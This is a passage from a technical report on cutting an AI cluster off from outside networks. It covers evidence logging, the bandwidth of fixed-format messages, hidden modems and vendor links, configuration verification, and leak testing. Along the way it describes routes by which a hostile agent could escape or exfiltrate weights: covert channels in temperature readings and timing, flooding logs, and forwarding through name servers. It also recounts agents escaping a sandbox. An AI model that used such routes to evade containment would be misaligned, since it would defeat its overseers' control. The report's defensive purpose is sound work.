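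Storing the logs on site avoids that risk. Three months of logs at 346 GB a day come to about 31 TB, which fits on a few drives. The NCSC suggests using a diode to bring logs and traffic captures into an isolated monitoring network, and a cluster can have a diode between its machines and an evidence store in the same building. Software in the cluster could then add records to the store but couldn't read it directly or receive replies from it. The store should never overwrite old entries to make room for new ones, because an agent could then erase the old entries by flooding the store with junk.

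CISA recommends keeping copies of logs off site so that nobody can alter or delete them. An isolated site can carry copies out on removable media, or lock a second copy in a room to which only the inspector has the key. A 20 TB drive could also carry out 20 copies of a 1 TB model, and a two-hour car trip would move that data at an average of 22 Gbit/s. Two people should therefore check what is on each drive before it leaves, and drives that have left should not come back.

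For most isolations, it is probably best to keep the full logs and evidence on site and send out only short summaries. A data diode fast enough to carry all the logs, at 32 Mbit/s, could also carry out 1 TB of model weights in less than three days.

### How much a fixed-format message can carry

A fixed format specifies every field in a message and the values each field may take. Government and military systems already exchange messages this way, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2021) notes. If the site sends n messages a day, and the fields can take v₁, v₂ and so on different values, the most information they can carry in a day is

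C = n × (log₂ v₁ + log₂ v₂ + …) bits

Suppose each message has 40 readings, each rounded to one of 16 levels, and 24 on/off fault indicators. A reading carries 4 bits and an indicator 1 bit, so the message carries 40 × 4 + 24 × 1 = 184 bits. One message every five minutes is 288 messages a day, for a daily total of 288 × 184 = 52,992 bits, or about 6.6 kB. At that rate, sending out 1 TB of weights would take more than 400,000 years.

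The limit holds even if an agent changes the GPUs' workload to encode information in the temperature readings, creating a covert channel (a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it). But a 256-bit encryption key would still fit into two messages.

The schedule has to be fixed too. If the sender could choose any second within each five-minute interval, the timing alone would carry another 8.2 bits per message, or about 2,400 bits a day. The presence of an extra emergency message would also carry information, so alarms have to wait for the next scheduled message, up to five minutes later. That delay is acceptable only if staff or automatic controls inside the building can respond sooner.

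A separate device has to enforce the format, because an agent could change a program running on the cluster's own servers. The NCSC recommends "known good" checks, which allow only data with the expected structure and values. It also advises decoding any encoded field and checking its contents. A free-text field for comments would defeat these checks because it accepts any text.

It also helps to send out a hash of the site's logs, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the logs change even slightly. Sending a 256-bit hash every hour adds 6,144 bits a day and lets outsiders check later that nobody has rewritten the logs since. The receiver can't tell a real hash from 256 bits that an agent has chosen, so the evidence store has to calculate the hash, out of reach of the cluster's software.

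### Evidence that investigators can rely on

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) recommends that investigators establish the sequence of events, record their own actions, and preserve the integrity and provenance of what they collect. For a cluster, much of this depends on preparation before the incident.

A network tap copies the traffic on a link for inspection. The usual optical tap splits off part of the light in a fiber, and staff have to unplug the fiber to install it. Installing a tap only after an incident therefore interrupts the link and leaves no record of earlier traffic. CISA recommends monitoring traffic flows at the main entry and exit points. Flow records show which machines communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged, but not the content, and they are small enough to keep for months. CISA also suggests full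 packet capture where appropriate. At 10 GB/s, an hour of traffic takes up 36 TB, so a site can keep a rolling copy of the last hour and freeze it when an alarm goes off. If the traffic is encrypted, the tap still shows large transfers out of the site, but not their content.

Investigators should have read-only accounts for viewing logs, settings and traffic records. Copying a running server's memory or opening its BMC console requires more privileges, so an administrator should do either at the investigators' request while the jump host records the session.

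Even a small difference between clocks can hide which event came first. Suppose the tap records an outbound connection at 14:03:10 and a server logs an agent starting at 14:03:12. If the clocks could be three seconds apart, nobody can tell from these times whether the agent opened the connection. Before correcting a clock, staff should record how far it is from the site's time source, because the correction changes the apparent time between entries made before and after it.

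Investigators should hash each file as soon as they collect it, work only on copies, and keep the hash somewhere the file's holder can't change it. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since they collected it, but not that its contents are true, because an intruder may have altered a log before then. A server keeps running while a tool copies its memory, so the beginning and end of a memory image come from different moments. A second image would have a different hash even if nobody had tampered with anything.

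CISA also recommends checking the software on network devices by comparing its hash with the one the vendor publishes. An isolated site needs to collect the vendor's hashes in advance.

### Custody and access

A chain of custody is a written record of who collected a piece of evidence, who has held it, and when and why it changed hands. CISA's *Chain of Custody and Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2023) explains that the practice also matters outside police work, because an operator without such records may be unable to answer doubts about its systems. CISA warns that if the chain breaks, nobody can guarantee that the records are accurate, and a court may refuse to admit them.

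NIST is less strict, and says responders may not need formal custody procedures for every incident, since most malware cases never lead to a prosecution. The operators of an AI cluster should probably use them every time, because nobody knows on the first day whether a regulator or foreign inspector will dispute the findings. The procedure costs little compared with the cluster. Two people seal the drive in a numbered bag and sign for it, and everyone who takes it afterwards signs too. NIST also notes that the organization has to budget for the hardware and software needed to read the data later.

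A memory image from a GPU server may contain part of the model, customers' messages and working passwords, so it needs the same protection as the weights themselves. NIST wants only authorized staff to see incident records, and says the person leading the response is often responsible for protecting them. A site could divide access like this:

- Data center staff see the live readings.
- The security team sees the logs and flow records.
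- Named investigators, working in pairs on site, see traffic captures and memory images.
- The inspector sees the agreed records, and examines anything containing weights or customer data on a screen in the building.

If the operator alone decides what counts as sensitive, it could use this last restriction to hide evidence from the inspector. The two sides should therefore agree on the categories before an incident. NIST (2006) recommended involving legal advisers in forensic work, and they could help settle these rules.

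NIST's current guidance covers cybersecurity incidents in general. Nelson's (2026) slides, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, list several roles that an AI system may have, including as the target of an attack or as a tool for deceiving people. Until NIST publishes something more specific, operators have to decide which AI records to keep. They could start with the prompts an agent received, its outputs and the commands it ran.

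### What the cut does to the evidence

Cutting the links changes the network that investigators want to examine. It starts to erase the list of open connections, which is some of the best evidence about an intruder.

| Evidence | What happens after the cut | How to preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Open connections on routers and firewalls | The entries expire, or staff clear them | Export the tables automatically every minute |
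| Open connections on servers | Many close within minutes | Copy the lists immediately |
| Routes learned from other networks | Routers delete them | Save the routing tables regularly |
| Text that a model was processing for an outside user | The software may cancel the request and free the memory | Configure it to save interrupted requests |
| Logs on their way to an outside server | They wait on each machine until its storage fills up | Switch to a log server inside the site |
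| Logs held by outside companies | The site loses access, and the companies eventually delete them | Ask the companies to preserve them |

Machines may be able to store logs locally for longer than expected. At two 500-byte entries a second, a device writes about 86 MB a day, so 1 GB of spare storage would last almost 12 days. Many network devices have much less, and some stop recording or overwrite the oldest entries when their storage is full.

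The cut can also change how hostile software behaves. A program that loses contact with its controller may shut down or delete itself, and an agent that loses its connections may start looking for another way out. Its attempts are useful evidence, so staff should leave the taps and the firewall log recording after they unplug the fiber.

Investigators may want to delay cutting the links so they can watch the intruder. NIST acknowledges this trade-off but warns that delaying on purpose can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems. It tells responders to consult the legal department before they redirect an attacker to a monitored environment. With an AI cluster, even a short delay can be damaging, because an intruder with a fast uplink can copy out the model's weights within minutes. If the site already saves its connection tables every minute, the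 person at the router can cut the links at once and lose at most a minute of that record.

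## Finding and removing undeclared links

An undeclared link is an external connection missing from the site's inventory, because people forgot it, a vendor added it or someone hid it. Staff can't cut a link they don't know about, so after cutting the known links they may wrongly believe the cluster is isolated and take risks they would otherwise avoid, such as letting a suspect agent keep running so they can study it.

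### Links that nobody listed

The capacities in this table are rough estimates for data leaving the site.

| Link | How it gets there | What it could reach | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular modem in a console server, power unit or cooling unit | The maker builds it in, or a technician adds it for remote repairs | Management network or facility systems | 50 kbit/s to 50 Mbit/s |
| Vendor support connection | The supplier sets up a tunnel during installation | The vendor's equipment and its neighbors on the network | 10 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s |
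| Wireless adapter or staff phone | Someone wants internet access at a workstation, or charges a phone from it | That machine and its networks | 10 to 500 Mbit/s |
| Machine attached to two networks | An engineer adds a second cable to finish a job | Both networks | 1 Gbit/s or more |
| Facility system managed from a vendor's cloud | The product connects to the cloud by default | Facility systems, possibly the cluster's management software | Up to 1 Gbit/s |
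| Unused or unrecorded fiber | Builders lay spare strands, or a canceled circuit stays in place | Whatever someone connects it to | 100 Gbit/s or more |
| Satellite terminal | Staff bought it as a backup, or a construction crew left it | Office or management network | 5 to 40 Mbit/s |

A modem in a console server is especially dangerous because an intruder who gets in through it could reopen the router ports that staff have just shut. An approved emergency modem carries the same risk, but staff know it is there and can unplug it.

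Modems are also hard to list because manufacturers buy them as parts and build them into other products, which may end up inside still larger ones. According to Dark Reading's *Millions of IoT Devices at Risk from Flaws in Integrated Cellular Modem* (2024), the security company Kaspersky said this made it hard to identify which products contained a family of flawed modems made by Telit Cinterion. The worst flaw let an attacker take over a modem with a text message. Text messages arrive over the phone network, so the site's firewall can't block them.

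Facility systems tend to accumulate vendor links because many suppliers maintain them. Cisco (2026) says that vendor access, fragmented ownership and poor visibility of what is connected make these systems difficult to secure. Cisco sells products for securing them, but the description is plausible. For example, the network team may not know that the chillers are monitored remotely, even if the facilities manager who signed the contract does.

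A machine attached to both the cluster and another network, such as the office network, can connect the cluster to the internet through that second network, even if the machine has no direct internet connection. A technician's laptop can create the same link temporarily if he plugs it into a management switch while it is using the office Wi-Fi.

Spare fiber is harmless until someone attaches equipment at both ends, but then it is usually the fastest of these links. A satellite terminal is slower and needs a clear view of the sky, so someone who inspects the roof has a good chance of seeing it.

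### Forgotten, vendor-installed and hidden links

How to look for an undeclared link depends partly on how it got there. A forgotten link usually leaves a trace, such as a monthly bill or an old line in a router's settings. A vendor can describe a link it installed if someone asks. A person who hides a link tries to leave no records and may disguise it as ordinary support equipment.

The closest public case from data centers is a forgotten exposure rather than a hidden modem. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs at just over 2,000 public internet addresses, which it tied to nearly 300 organizations. Their operators had left NVIDIA's monitoring tool DCGM Exporter open to anyone, although it is meant for use inside the data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell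 Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. NVIDIA has since fixed a flaw, also found by Lava, that let outsiders crash the monitoring. Cutting the ordinary uplinks would close this exposure, but the case suggests that many operators of GPU servers don't know what outsiders can reach.

People may disagree about a link's purpose even after finding it. In 2026 the security company VulnCheck reported three remote-access programs in routers made by the Chinese company Zbtlink. VulnCheck's technology chief, Jacob Baines, called one of them a "surveillance implant". Zbtlink replied that its remote support functions are only for authorized after-sale maintenance, according to The Standard's *Researchers discover additional backdoors in Chinese-made Zbtlink routers*.

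*Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that one program disguises itself as a normal part of the operating system, which is hard to reconcile with Zbtlink's explanation. Another program contacts outside servers on its own, so it works even behind a firewall. The operator of an isolated cluster has to remove such a router, whatever its maker intended, because someone outside can run commands on it.

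A vendor link that the customer approved can also become a way in for attackers. GL.iNet, another Chinese company, makes routers and KVM devices, which let someone use a computer's keyboard and screen remotely. On 20 November 2026 it discovered that attackers had broken into its cloud management service and installed malware on customers' devices. Help Net Security's *GL.iNet cloud compromise hits routers and KVMs, older backdoors also found* (2026) reports that one of GL.iNet's partners found signs of this attack or an older one on 166 of 199 routers it managed. One firm's routers may not be typical, but a forgotten KVM device in a server rack could give attackers much the same control as an administrator at the keyboard.

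### Radios in Chinese-made inverters and batteries

An inverter turns direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that most equipment uses. Data center backup power systems also contain inverters, so a radio hidden in one could affect an AI cluster.

On 14 May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found communication devices not listed in the product documents inside some Chinese-made solar inverters. The full story, which TechCentral carries, relies on two unnamed sources. One of them said that over the previous nine months experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The sources said someone could use the devices to bypass firewalls remotely. They did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices had been found, and Reuters could not determine how many products the experts had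 examined.

The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it called the distortion and smearing of China's achievements. Huawei, the world's largest supplier of inverters, declined to comment. The US Department of Energy neither confirmed nor denied the finds. It said manufacturers' disclosure of product functions was a significant challenge, and that undocumented functions "may not have malicious intent". The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" and wanted more details and named sources.

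The Department of Energy later had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. According to a Reuters report carried by WKZO, the department shared the resulting analysis, dated 20 January 2026, with some in the industry but did not publish it. The inspectors found no definitive evidence that anyone had deliberately added malicious wireless functions. Two inverters did not match their documentation, but the department judged both differences unintentional.

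pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices in Chinese solar* (2026) reports an innocent explanation from the same analysis. The documents for an installed inverter often list only the communication features that someone has switched on. An inverter could therefore contain an inactive radio that its documents omit, without anyone having meant to hide it.

This analysis weakens the Reuters report but doesn't refute it. If one inverter in 50 contained a hidden radio, a random sample of 30 would include none 55% of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). The analysis covers only inverters, so it doesn't settle the claim about batteries. Energy-Storage.news quotes a security executive who says there are documented cases of hidden communication equipment in Chinese inverters, but outsiders would need model numbers and photographs to check this.

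No public evidence shows that anyone has used such a device in an attack. DW reports no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. The trade group Green Power Denmark says that unexplained components found separately in Denmark had no link to the US inverter reports.

US transport agencies have nevertheless issued warnings. In an advisory of 20 August 2025, the Federal Highway Administration told authorities to list their inverters, scan them for radio signals and remove any undocumented radios, according to TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). On 29 January 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration advised railroads to treat inverters and battery management systems as networked equipment, not as passive appliances. Its *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01*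 (2026) relies on the Reuters story and a 2024 Department of Energy report, and does not mention the analysis completed nine days earlier.

The warnings therefore add little evidence that hidden radios are common. The advice in them is still good for a data center, because an ordinary support modem can break isolation just as effectively as a malicious one.

### Cellular modems on port cranes

In March 2024 Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that a congressional investigation claimed to have found over a dozen cellular modems on port cranes. ZPMC, a Shanghai company, makes more than 70% of the world's shipping cranes, according to Fortune (2024).

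Two House of Representatives committees published their report that September. The Record describes the study as Republican-led and quotes its finding that US ports had not requested the modems and that the contracts did not include them. The committees wrote that the modems were meant to collect data on how the equipment was used, and called them a "significant backdoor security vulnerability". By this account, the modems were links that the vendor installed without the ports' agreement.

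WTTL reports that a letter from House Republican leaders to ZPMC mentions one modem that was in a port's server room rather than on a crane. The room also housed the cranes' firewall and networking equipment. This modem is the part of the case most relevant to a data center, because if someone had connected it to the network behind the firewall, traffic could have bypassed the firewall in either direction.

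Lin's *ZPMC-made cranes pose no cybersecurity threat, says company* (2024) reports that ZPMC said its cranes pose no cybersecurity risk to any port and that the earlier news stories could mislead people. The US ports' trade association also asked for "more context" and cited Coast Guard testimony, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ports Provide Context Refuting Overblown Reports of "Chinese Spy Cranes"* (2024). ABI Research's *Spying from a Crane?* adds that the Coast Guard had found no malware or Trojan-type software.

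None of this shows that anyone used a modem to steal data or move a crane. The Record notes that the report does not specify exactly what the modems were. But the lack of malware is only partly reassuring, because a modem can provide remote access without it.

### Search methods and their blind spots

The cheapest way to search is to compare the paperwork with the equipment. Two people take the purchase records and drawings to every rack and plant room, and note each antenna, SIM slot or cable that they can't match to the records. This works well for forgotten equipment, but it misses radios inside closed cases and anything with a misleading label. For example, VulnCheck found that a cellular router sold as "Deep Orange" was a rebranded Zbtlink model, so a search of the records for Zbtlink would have missed it.

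Tracing cables takes longer because staff have to follow each one to its far end. They start where the ducts enter the building, since every fiber that leaves the site has to pass through a wall or floor. On a fiber they can use a reflectometer, which sends in a pulse of light and times the echo from the far end. Light travels about 200,000 km a second in glass, so an echo after 120 microseconds means the strand is 12 km long. If the drawing shows it ending in the next hall, something is wrong. Cable tracing can't find a radio link, and it can easily miss an ordinary-looking server that passes traffic between two networks.

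With port-level device authentication, a network switch keeps a port closed until the connected device proves its identity, usually with a certificate. This stops a stranger's laptop from joining the network, but it does not detect a modem on a serial port or a phone connected to an approved workstation. Many simple facility devices can't use certificates, so sites often admit them by their hardware address, which another device can copy.

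Passive traffic analysis identifies devices from the packets they send. Cisco says its product can reveal unsanctioned equipment and remote-access backdoors in data center facility systems. This method works well for finding a program that regularly contacts an outside server, such as the one in the Zbtlink routers. It is much harder to find a program that stays silent, such as BPFdoor, a backdoor that TelecomTV's *Telcos targeted by threat actor 'sleeper cells'* describes as becoming active only when it receives a specially made packet. The method also misses traffic that leaves through a modem, because that traffic never crosses the monitored network.

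Radio surveys, which the highway advisory recommends, use an instrument that shows the signal strength at each frequency. They can find a modem that is sending data, but they can miss an idle one, which transmits only for short check-ins. On low-power models, these can be hours or days apart. A survey also cannot detect a modem that is switched off, and a timer could turn it on after the survey team has left.

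A modem that transmits for one second a day, at a random time, has a one in three chance of transmitting during an eight-hour survey. If the instrument cycles through ten frequency bands, it spends a tenth of its time on the right one, so the chance of detecting the modem falls to about 3%. Staff phones use the same bands, so everyone should leave their phones outside during the survey.

Carrier records can reveal a modem even when it isn't transmitting. The operator asks its mobile and satellite companies for a list of every active SIM card and terminal on its accounts, and looks for any that match no known device. This misses prepaid cards and SIMs that a vendor or a foreign customer pays for. A carrier may also be able to list all the devices near the site, but it would probably need a legal order to share that list, which would include devices belonging to neighbors and in passing cars.

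Inspection on delivery can catch a radio before anyone installs the equipment. Staff open the case, look for antennas and SIM slots, and compare the circuit board with photographs of a trusted unit. They can rarely open every unit, and if 1% of a large shipment contained an extra radio, they would have to open about 300 units to have a 95% chance of finding one. They may also miss a radio built into a larger chip, and a repair technician can add one later. The Department of Energy also recommends detailed firmware analysis, which may reveal functions that are hard to see on the board.

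### Combining several checks

No single method covers every kind of link, so a site needs several. Suppose a records check finds a given link with probability 0.7, cable tracing with probability 0.5 and a radio survey with probability 0.4. If the three checks are independent, the probability that all of them miss the link is

(1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09

The 9% miss rate applies to each link. If the site has five undeclared links, the chance that the search misses at least one is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%.

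Checks of records, cabling and transmissions are often not independent, because a link that is hard to find by one method tends to be hard to find by the others. A person who hides a modem well will keep it out of the records, run no unexplained cable to it and set it to transmit rarely. The checks may also share a weakness. If one team does all three using the same floor plan, all three will miss any room that is not on the plan.

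The next table splits the links into an easy half and a hard half. Each check keeps the same average success rate.

| | Easy half | Hard half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records check finds the link | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Cable tracing finds it | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| Radio survey finds it | 75% | 5% | 40% |
| All three miss it | 0.2% | 44% | 22% |

The overall miss rate rises from 9% to 22%, and a well-hidden link has a 44% chance of being missed. In the worst case, the other two checks find only links that the records check has already found, and the miss rate is 30%.

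This also makes a clean result weaker evidence that no undeclared link exists. Suppose staff think there is a 20% chance that one exists. After three clean checks, that chance falls to about 2% if the checks are independent, but only to about 5% with the figures in the table. A clean result is even less reassuring if any undeclared link was probably hidden deliberately.

Checks are more independent when they rely on different kinds of evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to checking whether states follow rules on large-scale AI. They propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, ranging from security features in chips to interviews and whistleblower programs. They warn that states will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

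At a single site, interviews could add a lot for little money. A technician who helped install a hidden modem knows where it is even if no instrument can detect it, and might report it if given a protected way to do so. Outside inspectors can also help, provided they don't rely only on the operator's drawings. Repeating a radio survey on another day may catch a modem that rarely transmits, but repeating a records check with the same records is mostly a waste of time.

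### Removing links and preventing new ones

In an emergency, the person who finds an undeclared link should disconnect it at once. Otherwise, before disconnecting it, staff should photograph it, record its serial and SIM numbers, save its settings and find out what depends on it. A modem in a cooling unit may be the only way the unit's alarms reach anyone, so staff need to connect those alarms to a local system before removing the modem.

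Some equipment can't work without communication. A battery's management system can operate without outside communication, but the power conversion system, which charges and discharges the battery, has to communicate with higher-level systems (Idaho National Laboratory, 2025). At an isolated site, those higher-level systems should be inside the building.

Removing the radio is more reliable than disabling it in software, because an update or factory reset might turn it back on. The operator should ask the manufacturer to remove it or supply a version without one, since opening power equipment is dangerous and could void the warranty. Staff also have to cancel the SIM and change any passwords or keys stored on the device. GL.iNet's partner warned its customers that cleaning or reinstalling a hacked router does not invalidate the credentials an attacker has copied from it.

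The best time to prevent a vendor link is before the purchase. Idaho National Laboratory (2023) has published sample contract terms for the supply chains of batteries and inverters. For an AI cluster, a contract could require the supplier to:

- list every communication component, including inactive ones and empty slots for modems
- provide equipment that keeps working without the supplier's cloud
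- get written approval before any remote access or change of parts
- let the operator open and test any unit
- send a technician to the site when remote support is unavailable.

Such terms make it easier to get accurate documents from an honest supplier and compensation from a careless one, but they won't stop a supplier that is willing to lie.

Import rules offer some help with new equipment. In March 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC, added foreign-made routers to its Covered List, which blocks approval of new models. It added foreign-made power inverters on 28 July, citing the risk that someone could use their remote connections to switch them off or collect data (FCC, 2026). In August the agencies behind the ban narrowed it to inverters that contain a component for remote communication or are designed to accept one, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The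 same test is sensible for a data center, because a technician can install such a component in an empty slot in minutes.

The inverter ban does not remove equipment from existing sites. According to DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026), companies may still import, sell and use models that the FCC had already approved. Place of manufacture is also only a rough guide to danger, since a domestically made support modem connects to outside networks just as a foreign one does.

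Shielding a room with metal can block radio links that a search has missed. A shield that weakens signals by 60 decibels lets through one millionth of their power. An open door or an unfiltered cable can let signals leak through, and an antenna mounted outside bypasses the shield. Shielding also blocks mobile phones and emergency radios, so staff inside need a wired phone. Lining a small management room is much cheaper than lining a whole data hall.

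Sealing ports prevents many of the simpler mistakes. Staff disable unused switch ports, put locking plugs in USB and fiber sockets, and fit numbered seals that break when someone removes a plug. They have to check the seals, especially after a vendor's visit. They also disconnect spare fiber strands at the point where the fiber enters the building, and record each one. Phones are left in a locker at the door to keep them away from the machines. These measures deal with network links, but a computer can also leak small amounts of data to a nearby receiver through emissions such as heat, sound or light.

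## Testing whether the isolation holds

After searching for undeclared links and cutting the known ones, staff have to check that the isolation works. A port may have reopened, a filter may cover only IPv4, or two rules on different devices may together let traffic through. Software can check the settings of the site's routers and firewalls against every possible packet, but only for devices whose settings it has been given. Test traffic runs on the real equipment but tries only a tiny fraction of those packets. An operator needs both, along with measurements at the boundary, drills and deliberate attacks.

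### Checking every packet at once

A simple IPv4 filter checks two addresses, two port numbers and a protocol, which take up 104 bits and allow about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. Trying a billion of them a second would take more than 600 trillion years, so the software has to work with groups of packets.

Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012), in *Header Space Analysis*, treat a packet's header as a string of bits and every network device as a function. The function takes a header h that arrives on port p and gives the headers and ports that come out:

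T(h, p) → {(h₁, p₁), (h₂, p₂), …}

One function models what each device does to a packet. It returns an empty result if a firewall drops the packet, and a changed header if the device translates addresses. A second function records which ports the cables connect. Applying the two functions alternately traces the packet's path across the network.

To follow a group of headers together, the software writes x for a bit that can be either 0 or 1, so 1xx0 stands for four headers. It starts with every header a machine could send and removes those that each device drops. If no headers are left at any external port, no packet in the model can get out. Otherwise, the software works backward to find which packets the machine would have to send to reach that port.

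Kazemian and colleagues tried this on Stanford University's backbone, which had 16 main routers, more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 filter rules. Checking whether one part of the network could reach another took an average of 13 seconds on a laptop.

For a partially isolated cluster, let R be the set of packets that can leave and A the set that the allow-list permits. The isolation holds in the model if R − A is empty, meaning that only permitted packets can leave. If A − R is empty, the filters haven't blocked a connection that staff need.

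### Three sensible rules that leave a path open

Suppose a header has only four bits. The first two give the source, which is 00 for the GPU servers and 01 for the relay machines that are allowed to send data out. The last two give the destination, which is 10 for the company's security center and 11 for the rest of the internet. Destinations beginning with 0 are inside the site.

A GPU server can send any packet of the form 00xx. The network has three devices in a row, each with a reasonable rule:

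| Device | Rule | Reason for the rule | What is left of 00xx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Send packets for outside destinations to the gateway | All outbound traffic passes one point | 001x |
| Gateway | Replace a GPU server's address with the gateway's own relay address | Outsiders can't see the GPU servers' addresses | 011x |
| Firewall | Pass packets from relay addresses and drop the rest | Only relays may send data out | 011x |

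Something is left at the end, so the path is open. Working backward gives 001x, so a GPU server can reach both the security center and the rest of the internet.

The firewall does not block GPU servers, even though its rule appears to, because the gateway changes the second bit of the header before the packet reaches the firewall. Without the gateway, the servers would be blocked, because 001x and 01xx differ in that bit and have no header in common.

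The gateway should drop packets from GPU servers, rather than the firewall passing only packets from relays to the security center, 0110. The firewall rule would close the path to the internet, but a GPU server could still reach the security center.

Even professionals miss configuration errors. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) checked four properties of 152 real networks belonging to a large cloud provider and found 120 violations, some potentially serious for security.

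### What the analysis can miss

The best-known tool for this is Batfish, which Fogel, Fung and colleagues introduced in 2015 in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*. It uses the configuration files to predict how the network would forward packets, so an operator can check an isolation plan before applying it. If the check fails, Batfish gives an example of a packet that would get through and the rules that would allow it.

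The user also specifies in Batfish which links are up and which routes the neighboring networks announce. A site with four external links has 16 combinations of up and down links, and all of them are worth checking because traffic may take a forgotten path only after the usual ones fail.

*Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that many large companies use Batfish, including Oracle, which analyzes virtual networks in its cloud with it. The paper also reports analyzing networks of thousands of devices within minutes. *RoutingBench* (2026) reports much longer times for analyzing a single flow of traffic, over an hour with 3,000 routers and over four hours with 6,000. It concludes that Batfish cannot handle a data center with more than 10,000 routers. The results may differ because the running time also depends on the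 number of addresses and rules. Four hours is acceptable for a planned isolation but too long in an emergency, so the operator should analyze the emergency settings in advance.

Brown and colleagues also admit they can't guarantee that their models match real devices. Most of their errors came from undocumented router behavior, such as what happens when a setting refers to an undefined rule. They say engineers often find reports about packets with false source addresses uninteresting. Those reports matter for an isolated cluster because hostile software can put a false address on its packets.

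A more basic limit is that the model contains only the devices and cables someone entered. It omits any hidden modem, and any server that passes traffic between two networks unless staff add it. A perfect result therefore doesn't rule out undeclared links, and finding them requires a physical search.

The usual analysis also doesn't cover packet contents. A query to an approved name server looks like permitted traffic even if that server forwards it to the internet, as happened in OpenAI's September escape. Staff can account for this by modeling every proxy, name server and package cache as a device that might forward anything. The resulting false alarms will identify services whose own restrictions need testing.

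### Sending test traffic

Test traffic shows what the real equipment does. Staff try to connect from every network segment to an outside receiver that they control, using each protocol over both IPv4 and IPv6. They also test inbound connections.

| Where the test starts | What to watch for |
|---|---|
| GPU and storage servers | A test laptop may get different treatment from a real server, so run the test on a server |
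| In-band management network | Name lookup, time and login services may pass requests on |
| Out-of-band management network | BMCs can't easily run a test program, so connect a test device to a BMC's port with the same settings |
| Facility systems | Old controllers may crash on unexpected traffic, so use a separate device during maintenance |
| Public internet | Try every address block the site owns |
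| Sister sites and cloud accounts | Private links may bypass the internet firewall |

The receiver has to keep its own record of what arrives, because a packet can get out even if the reply can't get back. If every test packet carries its own number, staff can trace any that arrive to the segment they came from and the protocol they used.

A single failed connection attempt is weak evidence of isolation on a network with several paths. Routers usually assign each connection to a path according to its addresses, port numbers and protocol. Fogel and colleagues point out that a connection can fail because it happened to take a path that drops it, while a retry from another port gets through. If one path in four is open and routers assign connections evenly, a single attempt misses the open path 75% of the time. Twenty attempts from different ports all miss it only 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰).

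Testing five kinds of traffic from five internal segments over both IPv4 and IPv6 gives 50 combinations. A script can try each one 20 times, for a total of 1,000 connection attempts, in a few minutes. If they all fail, that result covers only the segments and traffic tested on that day. A service that wasn't tried, or a link that was down during the test, could still break the isolation.

### Why silence needs a positive control

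A test can also miss a leak because the test itself is broken. The outside receiver may be off, or the test server's own firewall may have stopped the packets before they reached the network. Staff should therefore run the same script before the cluster is isolated, to confirm that the packets arrive, and again afterward.

Alarms need a similar check, called a positive control. Staff make a forbidden but harmless connection, then confirm that the firewall logs it, the network tap records it and the right person gets the alarm.

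Suppose staff think there is a 10% chance of a leak. A working detector would catch it 90% of the time, but there is a 30% chance that the detector isn't working. If the detector stays silent, the chance of a leak falls to about 4%. If a positive control has just shown that the detector works, the same silence lowers it to about 1%. If the control fails, the chance stays at 10%.

The control has to resemble what staff are worried about. A detector that catches a 10 GB transfer may miss a one-kilobyte message, and a test on the main uplink doesn't show whether the alarm on the cooling network works. Some controls are best run without warning the people on duty, to check that they respond to the alarm.

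OpenAI did something similar when it replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the incident looked like when it tested the system, and an alert after 30 minutes would come too late to stop a theft of the weights.

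### Measuring what crosses the boundary

Staff can also check the links without sending test traffic, because every router counts the bytes that enter and leave each port. The counts should stop rising on a port staff have shut. On a permitted link, they should roughly match what the approved machines report sending.

Suppose the approved machines report sending 20 GB in a day, and the router's counter shows 21.3 GB. If packet headers account for 1 GB of the difference, 300 MB is unexplained. The header estimate may be wrong, but 300 MB is also enough for 300,000 one-kilobyte messages, so someone should find the cause.

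Byte counters can be misleading because some older ones have only 32 bits and return to zero after 4.3 GB, which takes less than four seconds at 10 Gbit/s. An intruder who controls the router can also falsify the counts. The carrier's count at its end of the link provides a separate check.

Many optical ports measure how much light they receive. An unplugged port should receive almost none. If a port that staff have shut down still receives light, the fiber is still connected and the equipment at the far end is on, so one command might reopen the link. On a working link, a sudden loss of half the light could mean someone has installed a splitter to copy the traffic, although a dirty connector can have the same effect. A technician can measure the light with a handheld meter instead of relying on the router's reading.

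The most detailed evidence comes from a network tap between the site's outermost firewall or router and the carrier. The tap records the traffic that actually leaves the site, which can then be checked against the firewall's log. If the log lists 500 blocked connections and one of them appears on the tap, the firewall let through a connection it logged as blocked.

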